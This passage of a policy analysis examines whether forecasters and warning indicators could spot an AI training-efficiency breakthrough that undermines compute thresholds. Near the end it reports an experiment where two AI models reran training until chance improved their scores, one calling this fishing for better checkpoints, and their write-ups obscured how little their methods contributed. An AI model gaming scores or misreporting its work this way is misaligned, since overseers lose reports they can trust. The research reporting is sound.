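AI could make indicators easier to track, because it can read far more material than a team of analysts. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. It considered the two most promising uses to be tracking indicators of conflict and working out the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens. It also cites reports that one company's AI predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that an American military system predicted Taliban attacks. These reports are hard to interpret without knowing how many false alarms the systems raised.

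AI models have become much more capable since then, but Balakrishnan and colleagues identified a shortage of data as one of the main obstacles, since major geopolitical events are rare and records of them are inconsistent. Efficiency breakthroughs in AI are rarer still. A better model might analyze a new training method faster than a human analyst would, but there would be few past breakthroughs on which to test how often its alarms are right. Running several copies of the model would not solve this, because copies that read the same paper are likely to make the same mistakes. If they all raised the alarm, an agency should treat that as little more than one indicator.

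## The track record of technology forecasts and AI forecasts

The Canadian audits found that intelligence analysts can be accurate about political events, but that is a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast technology. Technology forecasts often look ten or twenty years ahead, and few researchers have checked them afterwards. AI forecasts usually cover shorter periods, and most of those with known outcomes are recent. Both records contain much more evidence about how well people extend a visible trend than about whether they can foresee a new method.

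### Technology forecasts checked afterwards

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast period made a significant difference. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). For example, a forecast made in 2026 for 2036 would succeed if the event came between 2033 and 2039. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of longer-term ones did.

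Forecasters were equally likely to expect an event too early or too late. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts overall, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Experts may instead have chosen safer events to predict.

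Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result when they assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a commercial product or equipment in at least experimental use. The average accuracy was 0.76, with partial credit for partly correct forecasts.

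Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but the rule that Fye and colleagues used would accept only dates between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became a plain prediction. Their forecasts could not all have been correct, because one said aircraft would carry lasers that destroy other aircraft and another said aircraft would carry no laser weapons.

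Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about physical technology, averaging 0.87 against 0.65. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar difference among 100 innovations that two futurists predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of all the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Albright's explanation, which Kott and Perconti quote, is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. If he is right, the result gives more reason to trust forecasts of gradual gains in AI efficiency than forecasts of a break in the trend.

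Neither the 14% nor the 76% reflects technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a "far more profound limitation" of their study than any problem with the scoring. Their average would be the same even if no forecaster had predicted the most important weapon of 2020.

### Why fast-moving technologies are harder to forecast

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) avoided the problem of vague predictions by making their own forecasts of past costs. They used data on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. For each technology, they picked dates in the past, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the five years before each date, and projected that rate forward. They then compared 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

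In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so an unusually good year lowers all later costs instead of correcting itself the next year. If the shocks are independent, the typical error in a forecast (one standard deviation, in natural logarithms) is:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the technology's volatility, meaning how much its yearly changes vary. τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. Inside the square root, τ accounts for the shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and τ²/m accounts for possible error in estimating the trend. The table applies the formula to three of the technologies, using ten past changes for each. A 2-fold error means the actual cost could easily be half or twice the forecast.

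| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Typical error after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 2.4-fold | 10-fold | 41-fold |

These figures are somewhat too low. Good years tend to follow good years, so the actual squared errors were about twice what the simple formula implies. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the size of the errors well at almost every forecast horizon.

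In the table, as in the whole sample, technologies that improve faster are more volatile. Farmer and Lafond are not sure why, but the relationship is strong (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their data do not include AI training efficiency. If it followed the same pattern while improving threefold a year, which is faster than anything in their sample, K would be about 0.86. The central forecast for three years ahead would be a 27-fold gain, with about a two-thirds chance of a gain between 5-fold and 150-fold. Across that range, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need between 7 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even without any breakthrough, an official could not tell from this forecast whether the capability would be above or below the European threshold.

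Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden changes of trend separately, but their data contain several, so the measured errors reflect them. They conclude that these changes are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This may be slightly too optimistic, because they left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the full period, which a forecaster in the past could not have identified in advance.

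Agreement between forecasting methods can be weak evidence that a forecast is right, because the methods may make the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extending a trend over time with Wright's law, which links a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far. The two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases. Expert opinion can also be wrong for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

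### How often progress jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, attempts to count sudden jumps in technology. It measures each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

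AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 of them had jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events were clear jumps of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, though not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of a century or more.

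That rate is roughly an upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The results also depend on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps against a baseline of linear or exponential growth, but none against a curve that steepens faster.

The rate is hard to apply to AI training because efficiency already improves so quickly. At threefold a year, a century of progress would be a gain of about 5 × 10^47, which would reduce a 10^26 FLOP training run to far less than one operation. Even a ten-year jump, the kind of break Byrnes predicts, would be a 59,000-fold gain and would cut the same run to 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. A 30-fold breakthrough would matter a great deal for compute thresholds, but AI Impacts would not have counted it because it equals only about three years of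 progress. The count therefore neither supports nor rules out the 5% yearly chance of an efficiency breakthrough used in the earlier examples.

A paradigm shift may not appear as a jump in performance. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to adopt deep neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though it had only two years of earlier data, so the trend is uncertain. Chess programs also never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. An analyst who watched only for jumps might miss a new method that started on the old trend line and improved faster later.

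### What forecasters expected from AI

Early AI forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored predictions that machine-learning researchers had made in a 2016 survey. The predictions had a Brier score of 0.21, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Some of the judgements about which predictions had come true were subjective.

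The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included much more capable forecasters. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and biology and the others superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on past questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four outcomes in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

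| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that all four happen together only about once in 32,000 cases. But general progress in language models made all of them more likely, so the result is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The same people were too optimistic about carbon capture and about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so the result does not show that forecasters are always too cautious about technology.

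Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

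Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025 that the AI Digest organised around the end of 2024. Most of the 421 respondents worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the figures in brackets are scores after that announcement.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
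|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts' reference score) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
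| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

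The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, arose partly because some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Similar reasoning may have lowered the forecast for chemical and biological risk, but Epoch AI thinks the main mistake there was underestimating how much a model could help people with only basic scientific training. Respondents focused on whether AI would invent new threats, which was one of two ways to reach the high risk level.

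The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The starting figure on the survey form was out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed two- to threefold growth, which would have led to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point.

These respondents had an advantage over the 2022 forecasters because reasoning models had already arrived. o3 alone raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, more than half of the total rise by the end of 2025. Forecasters who answered after o3 was announced had to extend a new trend rather than foresee it. The AI Digest also opened a survey for 2026, whose year-end questions have not yet resolved.

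The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, superforecasters and the public. One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need for it. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

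The panel's longer-range forecasts vary widely. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would be between 2039 and 2065. The forecast's midpoint was 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for superforecasters.

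Since the previous summer, both groups had also raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. A single revision can be a reasonable response to news, but if the panel keeps revising upward, its earlier forecasts were probably too low.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Their companies benefit from high expectations, but a policymaker who completely discounted their forecasts would have made worse forecasts.

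### Errors of speed and errors of kind

Nearly all of these errors concern speed, with forecasters predicting too low or too high a number for a benchmark or quantity chosen in advance. A different kind of error occurs when the questions omit an important development. None of the results above comes from a question about whether longer reasoning would substitute for training compute, or whether a company could match leading models with a small fraction of their compute. So the available scores cannot show whether forecasters would have anticipated o1 or DeepSeek's V3.

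Individuals discussed the ideas behind both developments beforehand, but predictions in essays rarely include a probability and a deadline. Todd's forecast is an unusually clear example of correctly predicting the kind of progress but underestimating its speed. In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, inference scaling, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have worked so far, although o1 was already six months old when Todd made the forecast. The capabilities Todd expected by the end of 2026 turned out to be too low.

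Precise questions can also exclude an event that matters. In another wave of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used its export-control powers to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already on the market, so a policymaker who followed only the official answer would have missed it.

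Questions about an assumption are less vulnerable to this than questions about a particular mechanism. In early 2024, an organiser could have asked whether a model trained with less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP would match the original GPT-4 by the end of the year. DeepSeek-V3 would have settled that question five days before the deadline, and nobody would have needed to predict which company would build such a model or how. But someone would still have had to realise that the relationship between compute and capability was worth asking about.

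### AI systems as forecasters

Cheap forecasts could make it practical to ask many more such questions. An AI forecaster is usually a frontier model inside a program that guides it through research, reasoning and a final probability. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tested one by asking for the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecaster cited 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A team of human superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A competing system answered 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%, though this agreement doesn't show that any of them is right.

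Whether AI now equals the best human forecasters is disputed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of predictions about real events. De Neufville said a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans, but now thinks the two are close. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

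Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, rejects the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It notes that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their forecasts. Many of the questions concern things with plentiful data, such as interest rates or temperatures, rather than the unfamiliar problems that clients bring. Good Judgment also points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A model can score well just by copying those prices.

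The comparison may also be unfair to AI because it sets a single model against the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A reader raised this objection to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an October 2025 update on the same benchmark. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy considerably, so a crowd's median is harder to beat than one person's forecast.

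Live competitions avoid the problem of old human scores. The forecasting site Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a tiny gap compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

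A lead that small could easily be due to chance, though the sample may also be too small to detect a modest difference. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points, so an agency would need to choose its AI forecasters carefully.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and concludes that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. On such questions, the remaining dispute about parity matters little for policy, because either kind of forecaster would be useful and AI is far cheaper. At $8 each, 200 AI forecasts a week would cost $1,600. Alexander says it is unknown how far this skill extends to other kinds of question, including conditional ones about what would follow if some event occurred.

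A paradigm shift in AI is much harder to forecast than an election. There are few past cases, a company may hide the decisive facts, and there may be no market price to copy. Finding out which forecaster to trust would also take a long time. Suppose the true chance of a breakthrough is 5% a year, and one forecasting system always gives 5% while another always gives 1%. On average, it would take about 70 independent yearly forecasts before the results favoured the better system by 20 to 1. Researchers could shorten the wait by pooling forecasts of many different rare events, but only if skill at predicting other events carries over to AI.

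The evidence from humans gives little reason to assume that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters did not favour any particular view of the distant future. Forecasts can also fail to persuade. Astral Codex Ten reports that two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of an American–Chinese treaty to slow AI. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. An official who had based a policy on compute thresholds could dismiss an unwelcome forecast for the same reason, and nobody yet has the data to prove the official wrong.

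## Warning signs for a break with compute-based AI

Forecasters have no established record of predicting rare technical breaks, so a government that relies on compute thresholds or chip controls also needs to know which events to watch for. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a way to choose such events for AI in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), and enough has happened since to check their choices.

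### The canaries method

A canary, named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, is a research milestone that would open the way to many others. Cremer and Whittlestone look for canaries in three steps:

1. Interview experts from several fields, and ask only about what they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone.

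2. Map the dependencies. Mixed groups of experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, though not certain.

3. Pick the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. In a later version of the method, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, also count bottlenecks, which are single milestones that block the way to something important.

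They tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Of the 25 experts they interviewed, 14 worked in machine learning or another AI-related area of computer science. The others were three philosophers, two psychologists, two mathematicians and one specialist each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. One of the opening questions was what deep learning would never be able to do.

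The interviews produced 34 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone mapped the links between these milestones themselves instead of convening experts, so they call the results preliminary. Two warning signs stood out. The first was symbol-like representations, the ability to break an input into abstract, separate parts, which they expected to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. The second was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, which they expected to enable continual learning and learning from changing data.

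AI has clearly passed at least four of the 34 milestones: grammar, reading comprehension, answering questions about images, and mathematical reasoning. Language models already wrote grammatical text when the paper appeared, and in 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The first canary, symbol-like representations, gave no usable warning that language models would become good at mathematics. Cremer and Whittlestone set no test for such representations, so nothing could have triggered the warning. Someone could argue that the models must have acquired them before becoming good at mathematics, but only by reasoning backwards from the result.

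Flexible memory seems to be arriving only now. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports for Epoch AI that three recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. The map did not make mathematics depend on flexible memory, so it is consistent with mathematics arriving first. But it did make analogical reasoning depend on flexible memory, and by 2025 xAI's Grok 4 was already solving two-thirds of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which test a similar skill. Flexible memory could still be a good warning sign for continual learning.

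The interview questions may explain part of the failure. Experts asked what deep learning cannot do will list abilities they think require new methods, but several of those abilities came from larger models and more training instead. A regulator can also learn little about compute from the map, because only one of its 34 milestones mentions computing power. That milestone, "scalability", is the ability to learn new things without disproportionately more data, parameters or computation, and it did not become a canary.

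The method could still work with a different target event, such as a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matching frontier models on dangerous tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that identifying key milestones can also help researchers reach them. That risk would be higher for this target, because a public list of the steps towards powerful AI that needs little compute would also serve as a research plan.

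### Indicators for the five assumptions

The closest thing to a current warning sign in late 2026 is Magic's blog post *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reported in September that it had matched the text prediction of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the training compute, for roughly $500,000. It then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, to train a model that predicted text better than any open base model (a model that has had only pre-training). The larger run used around 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold.

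The table lists indicators for each of the five assumptions behind compute-based rules. The lead times are rough judgements of the time between the first credible sign and the point when several developers could build a dangerous model that the rules would miss.

| Assumption | Indicator | Data source | Likely lead time | Main false alarm | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tracks training compute | A model far below 10^25 FLOP matches frontier scores on unseen tests | Private benchmarks, with reported or estimated compute | 0 to 7 months | Distillation from a stronger model | Not seen. Magic compared itself only with open models |
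| Frontier training needs large clusters | A company without a large cluster produces a leading model | Chip sales, satellite images, company statements | 0 to 7 months | Rented or hidden chips | Not seen |
| Restricting chips restricts capability | A developer with restricted chips stays level for several generations of models | Capability indexes, smuggling estimates | Very little, since it takes years to establish | Smuggling, renting or distillation | Not seen. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average |
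| Others catch up only after a useful delay | The delay gets shorter | Dates when open models match earlier closed ones | About a year, if the delay shrinks gradually | Leading companies hold back their best models | No clear change |
| Change is gradual | A new method's gain persists as training runs get larger | Scaling tests at several sizes | 3 to 12 months | The gain fades beyond the largest test | Ambiguous. Magic tested up to 10^24 FLOP |
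| Change is gradual | Researchers who used to publish on a topic suddenly stop | Papers, conference records, job changes | 6 to 24 months | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Hard to read, because leading companies already publish little |

Only the last indicator could give a legislature the eighteen months that New York needed, but it is the weakest. The others could still prompt quicker steps, such as testing a suspicious model.

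Magic's post is relevant to three of the rows, but it counts as one piece of evidence because it all comes from one company. A 50-fold gain would equal about 3.6 years of progress at threefold a year, or 1.7 years at the tenfold rate that Anson Ho considers most likely. Magic's estimates of the gain range from 15-fold to 127-fold, depending on which of four open models and three kinds of text are used for the comparison.

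The gain may not persist at larger scale. Magic's models scored 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte on private code, where lower means less error, as compute rose in roughly tenfold steps from 10^21 FLOP. The last step improved the score by less than half as much as the one before, and the same happened on research papers and mathematics. Some slowdown is normal as errors approach a minimum, and the compute steps may not have been exactly equal. But a gain measured at 10^23 FLOP may be quite different at 10^26.

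Magic's results also are not direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, because models that predict text equally well can differ greatly after reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 did. The model that Magic matched used only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, judging by Magic's figures, so it was already below the European threshold.

Start-ups often produce ambiguous signals like this. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) describes another company, Subquadratic, which raised €26.8 million and announced a language model that needs much less computation to handle long texts. In June, outside tests by the data company Appen confirmed part of the gains but did not cover the headline claim that the model can handle twelve million tokens at once.

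A change in the test setup can also make a score jump when the model hasn't changed. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on one set of ARC puzzles, while writing only a sixth as much text, when testers let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. An analyst who compared a low-compute model in its best setup with a frontier model in its worst could mistake the effect of the setup for a breakthrough.

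The catch-up delay is easier to track. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open model in October was about as capable in cybersecurity as the top closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That is close to the average Chinese lag since 2023, though the two figures measure different things. The chip-control indicator is harder to interpret because not all the chips Chinese developers use are visible. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

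A sudden stop in publication can be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and inferred that the work had become secret. The silence was strong evidence because physicists had published freely until shortly before. OpenAI stopped describing its training methods years ago, so its continued silence reveals almost nothing. It would mean more if DeepSeek, which explained V3 and R1 in detail, suddenly stopped publishing its methods.

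### A tiny model as a test case

In October 2025, a paper from Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal appeared to meet the first indicator. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only 7 million parameters. TRM beat several well-known language models on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

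| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes. A two-layer network revises the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process. Training it for ARC took about three days on four Nvidia H100s. Even at full speed, those chips would have completed about 10^21 FLOP in that time, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists TRM as the winner of the competition's first prize for papers.

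Later tests suggest that TRM is a good puzzle solver but not the start of a general shift. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, December 2025) examined a public copy that scored 40%. The model relied on an identification code for each puzzle, and replacing the codes with blank or random ones reduced the score to zero. The official procedure also runs the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes the most common answer. With a single attempt, the model scored 29.25%. The first round of the repeated revision that gives TRM its name reached 94% of the final accuracy, so later rounds added little. These results apply to one copy of the model, which had fewer rounds of training than the original.

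In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether the design would help a language model. They adapted it to predict text one piece at a time, as language models do, and compared it with other designs at equal compute. An ordinary Transformer copied and reversed short sequences perfectly and got 80% of the characters right on addition problems. The adapted TRM scored between 10% and 12% on all three tasks. The models were very small, so the design might do better at larger sizes.

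Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, trained a 28-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) to write Python. It wrote better code than an ordinary model of the same size, but each training step took about 175 times as much compute. A Transformer with 47 million parameters and the same effective depth did better still. The TRM therefore saved parameters but not compute, which is what legal thresholds measure.

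The original paper already contained reasons for doubt. Grok 4 scored much higher than TRM, and the version of TRM that solved 87% of difficult Sudoku puzzles solved none of the mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau also pointed out that TRM gives one fixed answer to each question, whereas many tasks have several good ones. The follow-up tests still took ten months to appear. If TRM had been a real breakthrough, waiting for those tests would have used up most of the lead times in the table.

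Researchers are still working on the design, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) cites a long series of variants. Other small models also keep making news. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* covers one that scored 29.5% on reasoning problems for $0.0007 per task, although ChatGPT scored higher. Striking results on a single type of puzzle appear fairly often without a general shift, so another should hardly change an analyst's estimate. A small model that did well on many unrelated tasks it had not trained for would be much stronger evidence of such a shift.

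TRM shows that a model can learn a narrow skill with very little compute when the developer has plenty of examples with checkable answers. If such examples existed for a dangerous task, a specialised model might learn it using far less compute than any threshold, even while general-purpose AI still needed large training runs.

### Could AI find the breakthrough itself?

AI systems might discover a much more efficient training method, and researchers have begun to test how close they are. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to match a recent human invention they had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and were told to invent a training technique that beat a strong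 existing one.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. That figure corrects for its technique slowing training considerably; without the correction, it is 35%. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model's write-up made clear how little its method contributed.

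Two newer models already knew about SDPO from their training data, so their results are better evidence of their ability to implement an idea than to come up with one. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without naming it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The models' prior knowledge also limits the test as a long-term indicator, because each new round needs a human invention too recent to be in their training data.

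Models look more impressive in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well they choose experiments on eight tasks, including selecting training data and pre-training language models. The model being tested proposes each experiment and a separate coding model runs it, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100. The human baseline is the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts.

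Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. By this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined existing methods. But the human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so the tasks may not require invention. The models also had a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

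The results of the two tests are compatible if AI is good at improving a number it can measure but still poor at inventing new methods. Other results fit this explanation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to raise scores on safety benchmarks, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But in November, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, five models fell below target on 25 machine-learning research problems that required them to design their own measures of success.

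The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts every model in that family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

In the near term, AI is therefore more likely to speed up ordinary progress. Training efficiency is easy to measure in small experiments, so it suits the kind of search that AI already does well. If AI raised the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 10-fold, a fixed threshold would go out of date about twice as fast, with no single breakthrough to notice. Epoch AI has argued, however, that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

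### What outsiders cannot see

Most of the indicators depend on what companies choose to release. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 came from unreleased models, which the public could not test beforehand. A company could likewise use a more efficient training method internally without anyone outside noticing.

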